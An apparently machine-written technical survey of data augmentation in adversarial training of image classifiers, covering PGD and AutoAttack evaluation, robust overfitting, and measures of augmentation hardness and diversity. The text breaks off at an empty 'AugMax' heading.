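# Hardness and diversity of augmented images in adversarial training

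## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and why augmentation seemed not to help

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image, within a strict limit, to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network learns to give the right label anyway. Augmentation is an older and simpler practice that turns one labeled photograph into many through changes such as random crops, flips and color shifts. It is a standard way to reduce overfitting in ordinary training, but between about 2019 and 2023 researchers published contradictory results on whether anything beyond a simple crop helped at all in adversarial training. That dispute led to the narrower question of how hard the augmented images should be for the network and how much they should vary.

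### Attacks and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a person sees little or no change but a classifier gets it wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a one-step attack reduced a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%. The attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, a far larger limit than is customary for color photographs.

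The attack budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The usual budget there is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

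$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which finds weights that keep even that worst-case loss low. Augmentation applies a random transformation T, such as a crop or rotation, before the attack starts, so x + δ becomes T(x) + δ, and the attack can use its full budget on the transformed image.

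Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then pulls any value more than ε from the original image back to that limit. A common training setup on CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255, and four steps in the same direction are enough to move a pixel from its starting value to the limit. The number of steps usually goes into the name, as in PGD-10 or PGD-50. Adversarial training is slow because each weight update needs all these extra gradient computations.

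To check that PGD was a strong enough attack, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. Adversarial training lowered their network's CIFAR-10 accuracy on unattacked images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD-20 was 45.8%. Small networks trained this way sometimes predicted a single class for every image, an early sign that fitting attacked images takes more capacity than fitting clean ones.

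### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because a weak attack can miss adversarial examples, so any measured value is an upper bound on the true one.

PGD misses some adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced these failures to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make PGD fail, even though it changes none of the network's decisions.

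Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and leaves the user nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with no random component, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. For 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points; one defense fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Plain adversarial training lost much less accuracy, with Mądry and colleagues' model dropping 3 points. That is still more than most of the gains claimed for augmentation, so whether augmentation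 appears to help can depend on the choice of attack.

AutoAttack became the common test of adversarial robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to score more than 120 defended models.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as they can because test performance tends to keep improving even after the network has fitted its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can instead make a network less robust on test images. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training,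 while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They called this robust overfitting.

Robust overfitting appeared in every setting tested. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with a budget of 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves, but accuracy peaked lower and still declined. Wider networks were more robust overall, but the gap between their best and final performance remained.

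The usual measure of robust overfitting is robust accuracy at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) minus robust accuracy at the last. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) gives figures under AutoAttack for three networks that recur throughout this literature. PreAct ResNet-18 is an 18-layer residual network, which has shortcut connections around its blocks of layers. Wide ResNet-34-1 is deeper but thin, and Wide ResNet-34-10 has the same depth with layers ten times as wide. All three were trained on CIFAR-10 with only flips and crops as augmentation.

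| Network | Clean accuracy, best → last checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, best → last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-1 | 78.37% → 78.96% | 45.11% → 43.84% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 82.50% → 83.99% | 48.21% → 42.46% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 85.90% → 86.63% | 53.42% → 48.22% |

PreAct ResNet-18 loses almost six points of robust accuracy while its clean accuracy rises, so anyone watching only clean accuracy would think training was going well. The thin network loses just over a point, presumably because it lacks the capacity to fit the attacked training images closely.

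### Remedies that leave the images alone

Early stopping is the simplest. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them, and kept the checkpoint that did best. On PreAct ResNet-18 this gave 53.1% under PGD, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best score on the test set itself, so the procedure hardly depends on peeking. The result was awkward for the field. With its best checkpoint, the plain 2017 recipe reached 57.7% on a Wide ResNet, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES, a 2019 method with a more elaborate loss that people had taken for a real algorithmic advance. (Both figures are under PGD-20. AutoAttack later took about 4.6 points off the 58% that Rice and colleagues had reported for their released model, in Croce and Hein's tests.)

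Weight averaging replaces the network's final weights with a running average of its weights during training, which smooths out the jumps between updates. By itself, it does not prevent the decline in robust accuracy late in training. In Li and Spratling's runs, it raised PreAct ResNet-18's best AutoAttack accuracy from 48.21% to 49.18%, but raised the last checkpoint's accuracy only from 42.46% to 42.93%.

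Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, started from the observation that PreAct ResNet-18 ends training with 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images. Across several training methods, a smaller gap of this kind went together with a flatter loss, meaning that small changes to the weights raised the loss less. So they made flatness a target. At each step their algorithm does the following:

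1. It perturbs the images with PGD.
2. It shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss over the whole batch, limiting the shift in each layer to a small fraction (0.5% in their main experiments) of that layer's size.
3. It computes the training gradient at this worsened point, removes the shift, and applies the update.

The method adds about 8% to training time. Best accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.79% to 55.39% on PreAct ResNet-18. On Wide ResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack, it rose less, from 52.60% to 54.04%. Unlike early stopping, the method raises peak robust accuracy and can use the second half of training.

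### The common augmentations

Papers on this subject draw on a small stock of augmentations, nearly all of which came from ordinary training.

| Augmentation | What it does to a training image |
|---|---|
| Flip | Mirrors it left to right, half the time |
| Pad-and-crop | Adds a border, usually 4 pixels, then cuts out a random window of the original size |
| Cutout | Blanks out a square patch at a random position |
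| Mixup | Blends two whole images, and their labels, in a random proportion |
| CutMix | Pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels to match |
| AutoAugment | Applies color and shape changes from a policy found by automatic search, along with flip, pad-and-crop and Cutout |
| TrivialAugment | Draws on a similar set of changes at random, with no search |

The baseline augmentations, flip and pad-and-crop, reduce robust overfitting. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) removed them one at a time, and robust overfitting got worse with each removal. With no augmentation, robust accuracy improved only during the first 5% of training.

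Given that, stronger augmentation ought to have helped more. Rice and colleagues tried Cutout and Mixup on PreAct ResNet-18 over a range of strengths, and at the best settings they got this under PGD-10:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Cutout, 14-pixel patch | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |

Both methods failed to prevent the overfitting at weak settings and kept the network from fitting the data at all at strong ones. Wu and colleagues reran them at the same settings and reached the same conclusion. The only kind of extra data that clearly beat early stopping in the 2020 experiments was a set of 500,000 images with machine-made labels, which raised the best checkpoint to 59.8%.

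Cutout and Mixup reduced the late decline in robust accuracy to two or three points. They did not raise the peak by a useful amount, and early stopping already reached that peak without them. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that such augmentations did raise the peak when combined with weight averaging. But for augmentation on its own, the view in early 2021 was that nothing did better than cropping and flipping with early stopping.

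### The AutoAugment episode

Tack and colleagues then reported what looked like a clear counterexample. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and AutoAugment, and at the last checkpoint robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 55.18%, against 44.86% for the baseline and 49.95% for Cutout alone. With AutoAugment, the late decline in robust accuracy nearly vanished. They attributed this to diversity, arguing that earlier attempts had used too narrow a range of transformations.

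Earlier papers had found AutoAugment no better than the baseline. Tack and colleagues suggested that the results conflicted because those papers had trained with TRADES, under which strong augmentation makes a network's predictions much less confident. Their own TRADES runs partly supported this explanation, with AutoAttack accuracy of 46.32% for the baseline and 46.03% with AutoAugment. Delaying AutoAugment until epoch 100 raised accuracy to 48.50%.

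For AutoAugment with plain adversarial training, however, they had published only PGD results. Li and Spratling repeated the training with the same settings and measured robustness with AutoAttack. The last checkpoint scored 48.71%, compared with 48.21% for the baseline with early stopping.

The half-point difference could easily be noise, because the baseline's figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. On the thin Wide ResNet-34-1, AutoAugment did worse than the baseline, 43.28% against 45.11%. On that network, the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD was also weaker under AutoAttack than the one at the end of training.

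Two things inflated the original ten-point gain. First, it compared last checkpoints, so it included all the accuracy that early stopping would have recovered. Against the baseline's best checkpoint, which Tack and colleagues put at 52.67%, the PGD gain was 2.5 points. Second, it was measured with PGD, and most of the remaining gain disappeared under AutoAttack. It is less clear why PGD overestimates the robustness of these networks in particular. Tack and colleagues conjectured that very low confidence leaves a network vulnerable to AutoAttack. In one variant of their own method, for example, PGD-100 accuracy rose from 50.83% to 53.58% while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 46.32% to 43.25%.

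It would be wrong to conclude that AutoAugment did nothing. Last checkpoint against last checkpoint, under AutoAttack, it still gained more than six points in Li and Spratling's runs. They also retested the other augmentations on PreAct ResNet-18, this time tuning the strength of Cutout and CutMix for the network:

| Augmentation | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, last checkpoint |
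|---|---|---|
| Flip and pad-and-crop | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83% | 48.62% |

All four peak above the baseline, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, which is a less negative result than the one from 2020. Tuning probably explains part of the difference. The best Cutout patch was 20 pixels wide for PreAct ResNet-18 and 8 for the thin network, so a single setting taken from another paper could easily have missed the gain. But at the end of training, none of the four is more than half a point above the plain crop with early stopping.

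These augmentations differ in hardness and diversity. Li and Spratling measure hardness as the ratio of a reference model's robust accuracy without the augmentation to its robust accuracy with it. Diversity is the range of different images an augmentation can produce. Researchers disagree about how much of each is best. Some want both as high as possible, because they think a network learns most from varied images that it finds difficult. Li and Spratling also want high diversity, but would limit hardness to what the network has the capacity to handle. Others agree that a balance is needed but doubt that one fixed recipe can achieve it, so they have the training process learn it for each image. Others blame the hardest examples for much of the damage and would soften them or leave them out. Some think the design of augmentations is a minor issue, because adversarial training mostly lacks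 images.

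## How hardness and diversity are measured

Papers on adversarial training call three different things "hard". One is an augmentation that makes images in general easier to attack, as a 30-degree rotation does. Another is a single training image that the network is slow to fit, perhaps because the photograph is ambiguous or has the wrong label. The third is an attack with a large budget or a thorough search. This section uses "hardness" for the augmentation, "difficulty" for the image and "attack strength" for the attack. The papers use these terms more loosely. For example, *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses "sample hardness" for a score it gives to individual images.

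### The hardness ratio

For their hardness ratio, Li and Spratling use a reference network M that has had adversarial training on unaugmented images, and PGD-50 as the attack:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{Robustness}(M,\, D_{\text{test}})}{\text{Robustness}(M,\, D'_{\text{test}})}$$

D_test is the original test set and D′_test is the same set after augmentation. An augmentation that changes nothing has a hardness of 1, and hardness rises as the augmented images become easier to attack. The reference network classified 46.93% of the original test images correctly under PGD-50, so an augmentation that lowers this accuracy to 30% has a hardness of 46.93 / 30 = 1.56.

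One reference network can score any number of augmentations without further training, and the ratio puts degrees of rotation and pixels of cropping on a common scale. Li and Spratling used it to calibrate 12 transformations. They set seven levels of hardness, at robust accuracies from 45% down to 15% in steps of five points, and looked for the strength at which each transformation brought the reference network down to each level. Half of the transformations are in this table:

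| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the reference network (PGD-50) | 45% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Hardness ratio | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 1.87 | 2.34 | 3.12 |
| Rotate, degrees | 3 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 31 |
| Translate sideways, pixels | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Cutout, width of patch in pixels | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
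| Cropshift, rows and columns removed | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Brightness, 1 = unchanged | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Color, 1 = unchanged, 0 = gray | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | – | – | – |

Cropshift, Li and Spratling's variant of pad-and-crop, cuts out part of the image and moves it to a random place on a black background. By this scale, tilting an image by 31 degrees lowers the network's accuracy as much as blanking out a third of it. Color stops at level 3, as does Sharpness, which is not in the table. Both have a strength between 0 and 1 that is almost 0 at level 3, so presumably even a fully gray image would not lower the network's accuracy to 30%.

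Because the levels are evenly spaced in robust accuracy, they are unevenly spaced in the ratio, which rises by 0.13 from level 1 to level 2 and by 0.78 from level 6 to level 7. Each strength matches its level only approximately, since the measured accuracy is close to the nominal accuracy.

Some augmentations have no single strength that the ratio can calibrate. Standard Cutout may place its patch partly outside the image, so patches of the same nominal size remove different amounts. Li and Spratling had to force the patch inside the image before they could assign it a level. Pad-and-crop varies in a similar way, since with a 4-pixel border the random window may trim four rows and four columns, or nothing.

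### Translate and Color break the pattern

The reference network was not trained on the augmentation it scores, so the ratio measures how poorly a network performs on unfamiliar images. Li and Spratling use it as a proxy for how hard those images are to fit during training. The proxy works well enough for most of the 12 transformations, in that robust overfitting shrinks as the level rises. The exceptions are color, horizontal translation and vertical translation.

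Networks trained with any one of the three transformations at level 3 overfitted about as much as a network trained without augmentation and finished with about the same robust accuracy, although other levels of the same transformation did help. For Color, Li and Spratling suggest a loss of diversity, because a strength of 0.1 turns all the colorful images nearly gray. They have no explanation for why a 4-pixel shift fails when shifts of 3 and 6 pixels don't.

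Even apart from level 3, translation shows no clear trend as its strength increases. Li and Spratling's explanation for this is more convincing. The object is in the middle of most CIFAR-10 images, so a sideways shift removes background and leaves a black strip at one edge. The strip is a new pattern for the network to learn, but widening it adds little, whereas stronger shear distorts the object more.

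An 11-pixel shift thus gets the same score as a 31-degree rotation, though it is easier to learn. One likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it can easily learn to handle shifted objects once it has seen some. Li and Spratling call the anomalies a "defect" in the measure and leave fixing it to later work. They also left these three transformations out of their main graphs of hardness, which makes the trends there look more consistent than they are in the full results.

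The ratio also depends on the reference network, as Li and Spratling acknowledge when they describe hardness as model-specific. Their strengths come from experiments on the thin Wide ResNet-34-1, and a 15-degree rotation might not score 1.56 on PreAct ResNet-18. If the reference network had been trained with the usual random crops, its training data would have included shifted images, and translation would probably score much lower. Attack strength can also change the ratio, because a stronger attack lowers both robust accuracies but not necessarily in proportion.

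### Affinity and Diversity in ordinary training

Li and Spratling adapted their ratio from a measure called Affinity. It comes from Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, a study of ordinary training with no attacks. They define it as

$$\text{Affinity} = \frac{A(m,\, D'_{\text{val}})}{A(m,\, D_{\text{val}})}$$

where m is a network trained on clean images, A is its accuracy, and D_val and D′_val are a held-out set before and after augmentation. An Affinity of 1 means that the augmentation has not shifted the images in any way that matters to the network, and lower values mean a larger shift. Hardness is this fraction turned upside down, with robust accuracy in place of ordinary accuracy. An augmentation with a hardness of 1.56 would have a robust Affinity of 30 / 46.93 = 0.64.

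Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why their measure, Affinity, is based on a network's accuracy and not on a distance between images. A network has learned the boundary between two clouds of points, one for each class. Shifting both clouds along the boundary increases a standard statistical distance such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but no prediction changes, so Affinity stays at 1. Affinity drops if the clouds shift across the boundary.

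Their second measure, Diversity, is a ratio of training losses:

$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D'_{\text{train}}}[L_{\text{train}}]}{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[L_{\text{train}}]}$$

Diversity can be measured as the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation divided by that of a network trained without it, since more varied data should be harder to fit. This takes a lot of computation because each augmentation needs its own training run, though the loss after ten epochs tracked the final value well.

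However, a high training loss can have causes other than variety. An augmentation that replaced every photograph with the same gray square would produce no variety, but the network could do no better than guess, so the loss and the Diversity score would be very high. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues similarly point out that a search for augmentations with a high training loss would, without some other constraint, end up erasing all the information in the images.

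Affinity and Diversity were computed for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and more than 220 on ImageNet. Neither measure predicted test accuracy by itself. Cutout with a 16-pixel patch, for example, had an Affinity below 0.83 and still raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than two points. The two measures together predicted accuracy better. Among augmentations with similar Diversity, those with higher Affinity consistently performed better, and among those with similar Affinity, higher Diversity generally helped.

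In pairs of augmentations, the one with the higher test accuracy also had higher Affinity, higher Diversity or both in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet. Much of this agreement could occur by chance. Two measures unrelated to accuracy and to each other would produce it in 75% of pairs, because the only exceptions would be pairs where the more accurate augmentation is lower on both. If augmentations that are high on one measure tend to be low on the other, the rate expected by chance is higher still.

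*DivAug* (2021), a paper on automated augmentation, reports that tendency. It compares the loss-based Diversity with a second version, Variance Diversity, which measures the spread among several augmented copies of the same image. Both traded off against Affinity to some extent, and the paper suggests that there may be a "sweet spot" between Affinity and Diversity. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had already found something similar in one experiment, in which they rotated images by 60 degrees and varied the share of images rotated from 10% to 90%. As the share grew, Affinity fell steadily, while test accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at intermediate values of Affinity and Diversity.

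### Did the original study recommend harder augmentation?

Li and Spratling write that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues propose maximizing both hardness and diversity. In contrast, Li and Spratling find that too much hardness is harmful, and they conclude that ordinary and adversarial training may need fundamentally different augmentations.

The original study, by contrast, recommends high Affinity, which means a small shift and therefore low hardness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) likewise reports, based on several empirical studies, that networks benefit most from augmentation with both high affinity and high diversity.

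The misreading may have come about because a high value of one measure is a low value of the other. It may also have come from the definition of Diversity. An augmentation that raises the training loss is "hard" in the everyday sense, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues want a higher training loss. But they count this increase as diversity, and Li and Spratling can't count the same quantity as both diversity and hardness.

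With the correction, the two kinds of training look more alike. In both, diversity helps and moving far from the original images does harm. A narrower disagreement remains over whether some hardness is useful in itself. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues treat an augmentation's low Affinity as a drawback that may be necessary to gain Diversity. Li and Spratling find that moderate hardness can reduce robust overfitting even when they keep diversity low.

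### The difficulty of a single image

An augmentation's hardness is an average over a whole test set, whereas difficulty is a score for one image, which researchers usually calculate by tracking that image through training.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, use a rank. They record the loss on the attacked version of each image at every epoch and average it over training. They write this average as L̄(x), and define

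$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) < \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where x̃ is an image drawn at random from the same set. In words, d(x) is the share of images with a higher average loss than x, with ties counting half. An image with a lower loss than 90% of the set scores about 0.9. The scale runs against intuition, with the most difficult images near 0 and the easiest near 1. On CIFAR-10, the easiest images of a class look much alike. The most difficult ones are more varied, and many are ambiguous or even have the wrong label.

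*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) selects difficult images by a simpler measure, the accumulated 0-1 loss, which is the number of epochs in which the network gets the image wrong. The choice between this count and the average loss probably matters little. When Liu and colleagues computed their rank from 0-1 errors instead of losses, the two versions had a correlation of about 0.95.

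Lee and colleagues also use the EL2N score, which Paul and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is the length of the error vector, averaged over networks or over training:

$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A confident correct prediction scores close to 0. With ten classes, spreading the probability evenly scores 0.95, and complete confidence in one wrong class scores 1.41, the maximum. The score approximates the size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's weights, which is how strongly the image influences weight updates.

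The score of Ramesh and colleagues uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the image's pixels. They call it the average input gradient norm, or AIGN:

$$\text{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \nabla_x^{\,i}\, l(x, y) \rVert_2$$

N is the number of epochs and l is the loss. The gradient drops early and stays low for images that the network learns quickly, but it remains high for much of training for atypical ones. Of these scores, AIGN is the most directly linked to attacks, because PGD follows the same pixel gradient. When that gradient is large, a small change to the pixels can raise the loss a lot.

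| Score | What it averages or adds up over training | Most difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of average adversarial loss | Loss on the attacked image, then ranked within the set | Near 0 |
| Accumulated 0-1 loss | Epochs in which the network misclassifies the image | High |
| EL2N | Distance between predicted probabilities and the label | High, at most 1.41 |
| AIGN | Size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels | High |

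### How far difficulty depends on the network and the attack

Hardness changes with the reference network, but Liu and colleagues claim that difficulty hardly does, and treat it as a property of the image once the type of attack is fixed. To test this, they computed the rank d(x) of each image in two settings and averaged the absolute difference over all images. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33 on this measure (Liu and colleagues give 0.375). Rankings from an 18-layer ResNet and the larger Wide ResNet-34 differed by only 0.03, and training the ResNet for 200 epochs instead of 100 made a difference of 0.02. Changing the attack had a much larger effect, with a difference of 0.17 between rankings from clean images and from PGD-attacked images.

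The two comparisons are not quite consistent. In the comparison of attacks, repeated runs of the ResNet differed by 0.0189 on clean images and by 0.0857 under PGD. In the comparison of networks, they also differed by 0.0189, although Liu and colleagues say this comparison used PGD. The matching figures suggest that they may have compared the networks on clean images. If so, the evidence that difficulty is independent of the network comes from ordinary training, and even two runs of the same network agree less under PGD. The comparison also covers a narrow range of designs, since both networks are residual networks.

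Ramesh and colleagues similarly describe AIGN as a model-agnostic property of the dataset. They compare scores from a ResNet-18 with scores from VGG-16, a somewhat wider test because VGG-16 is an older design without shortcut connections. They rely on this stability to compute the scores once with one network and reuse them for others. But they also find that adversarial training shifts the distribution of scores upward, so AIGN also depends on the kind of training.

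Difficulty may also depend on the augmentation. Liu and colleagues trained networks on clean images, then ranked test images by difficulty after applying various corruptions, several of which resemble common augmentations. Compared with the ranking for clean images, changing the brightness moved the ranking by 0.13 and changing the contrast moved it by 0.32, about as much as replacing it with a random ranking. Corrupting test images is not the same as training with augmentation, but the result makes it risky to assume that images scored as difficult without augmentation will remain difficult with it.

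Stronger attacks widen the gap in EL2N scores between easy and difficult images. Lee and colleagues compared the scores of the 10,000 easiest and 10,000 most difficult CIFAR-10 training images in networks trained with attack budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The easy images had low scores at every budget, while the scores of the difficult images rose markedly as the budget grew. A simple model explains the difference. Easy images lie far from the boundary between classes, where the network's confidence is near its maximum and a small perturbation changes little. Difficult images lie close to the boundary, where the same perturbation has a large effect.

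### Type, spatial and strength diversity

Li and Spratling do not use the loss-based Diversity measure. They vary diversity directly, in three ways, while trying to keep hardness constant.

Type diversity is the number of different transformations in use. The experiments used pools of up to ten transformations of roughly equal hardness, with one chosen at random for each image during training. A pool of one changes every augmented image in the same way, while a larger pool mixes different kinds of change, such as rotations and shifts in brightness.

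Spatial diversity is the number of places where a transformation can act at a given strength. A 4 × 4 pixel Cutout patch fits into a 32 × 32 pixel image in 29 × 29 = 841 positions (Li and Spratling count 28 × 28). A rotation by a fixed angle has only two versions, clockwise and counterclockwise. To isolate the effect of spatial diversity, Li and Spratling compared ordinary Cutout with a version that picks one position at the start of training and uses it for every image. They did the same with Cropshift. The fixed and moving versions remove the same number of pixels.

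Strength diversity is the range of augmentation strengths. Li and Spratling compared networks trained only at level 4 with networks trained at levels drawn at random from 3 to 5, 2 to 6 or 1 to 7. Because the levels are evenly spaced, widening the range changes the spread of strengths but not the average hardness. A uniform mixture of levels 1 to 7, for example, gives the reference network an average robust accuracy of 30%, the same as level 4 alone, so the hardness ratio is still 1.56.

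Hardness is less well controlled for type diversity, because the pool of ten includes Color and both translations, whose measured hardness levels don't reliably match how hard they are to learn. The three kinds of diversity also can't be compared numerically. Going from one rotation angle to seven and going from one Cutout position to 841 both increase diversity, but we can't tell from these definitions which increases it more.

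Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues showed that variety itself matters. Mirroring every CIFAR-10 image left to right, every time, gave 89% test accuracy, slightly below the 89.7% of a network with no augmentation. Mirroring each image half the time gave 93%, because the network then trains on two versions of each image instead of one. More generally, when they applied a random augmentation once to the whole training set and kept the result fixed, almost every augmentation did worse than none.

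### Entropy

Entropy gives a single number for how evenly an augmentation policy spreads its choices. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, use it in a study of ordinary training for unfamiliar kinds of test image. If a policy picks transformation T_i with probability P(T_i), its entropy is

$$H(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(T_i)\, \log P(T_i)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A policy that chooses among eight transformations with equal probability has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum for eight options. If one transformation instead has probability ½ and the other seven have probability 1/14 each, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × log₂ 14, or about 2.4 bits. That is as much variety as an equal choice among slightly more than five transformations.

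Cho and Chunara use the formula to compare random augmentation with policies that choose transformations according to their effect on a loss. The random policy has entropy log n, and any policy that favors some transformations has less, so targeting the loss reduces diversity as measured by entropy. Cho and Chunara don't assume that more entropy is always better. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits rotated 45 degrees one way and then on digits rotated 45 degrees the other way, and its accuracy on the first set fell to 25%.

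Entropy over transformations does not measure how different the resulting images are. Eight rotations between 10 and 11 degrees give 3 bits, the same as eight unrelated transformations. It also leaves out spatial diversity, because Cutout counts as one transformation no matter how many positions it can use.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues considered a version that partly closes this gap, the entropy of the augmented image given the original, H(X′|X). It counts distinct outputs, so a 4-pixel Cutout patch with 841 equally likely positions scores about 9.7 bits, and a rotation by a fixed angle in either direction scores 1 bit. It needs no training or reference network, but it still counts near-identical images as different. They also note that the right definition is less straightforward for transformations that vary continuously, such as a rotation by any angle up to 30 degrees.

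## The view that samples should be made as hard and as varied as possible

The min-max objective already trains the network on the worst perturbation of each image, and the same reasoning can extend to augmentation. Instead of drawing a transformation T at random, training could use the one with the highest loss from a set S of allowed transformations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{T \in S} L(\theta,\, T(x),\, y)\Big]$$

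A second argument is that a network learns little from easy images. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the score of the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The gradient is 0.01 when p is 0.99, and fifty times as large when p is 0.5. An image that the network already handles well therefore changes the network very little, though it takes as much computation as any other. Variety matters because a network can adapt to one hard transformation and still fail on others.

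Three methods from 2019 to 2022 apply parts of this view. Adversarial AutoAugment and AugMax search for augmentations that raise the loss, but in ordinary training, with no attack on the pixels. MLCAT uses adversarial training and raises the loss on images where it is low, but its only augmentations are flips and crops. All three measure an image's hardness by its loss on the network being trained, so its hardness changes as the network improves. Li and Spratling's hardness ratio uses a fixed reference network instead.

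### Adversarial AutoAugment

AutoAugment's policy stays the same throughout training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, argued that in a long run the classifier sees every version of each image repeatedly and overfits anyway. They therefore trained a second, small network alongside the classifier to keep changing the policy. A policy consists of five pairs of operations, chosen from 16 operations at ten strengths each, which allows about 10²² policies. Each epoch goes as follows:

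1. The policy network generates eight policies.
2. The classifier trains on eight copies of every batch, one for each policy.
3. The classifier's average loss under a policy, relative to its loss under the others, becomes that policy's reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy network so that policies with high rewards become more likely.

On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained this way had a test error of 1.90%, against 2.68% with AutoAugment. On ImageNet, the error of a ResNet-50 was 20.60%, against 22.37%. Zhang and colleagues also built up the ImageNet result in stages:

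| Training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Test error |
|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 23.69% |
| Eight copies of each batch, standard augmentation, smoother learning-rate schedule | 22.70% |
| Eight copies, random policies | 21.68% |
| Eight copies, policies from the policy network | 20.60% |

Random variety and the search for a high loss each took about one point off the error. All these figures are for clean images.

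### AugMax

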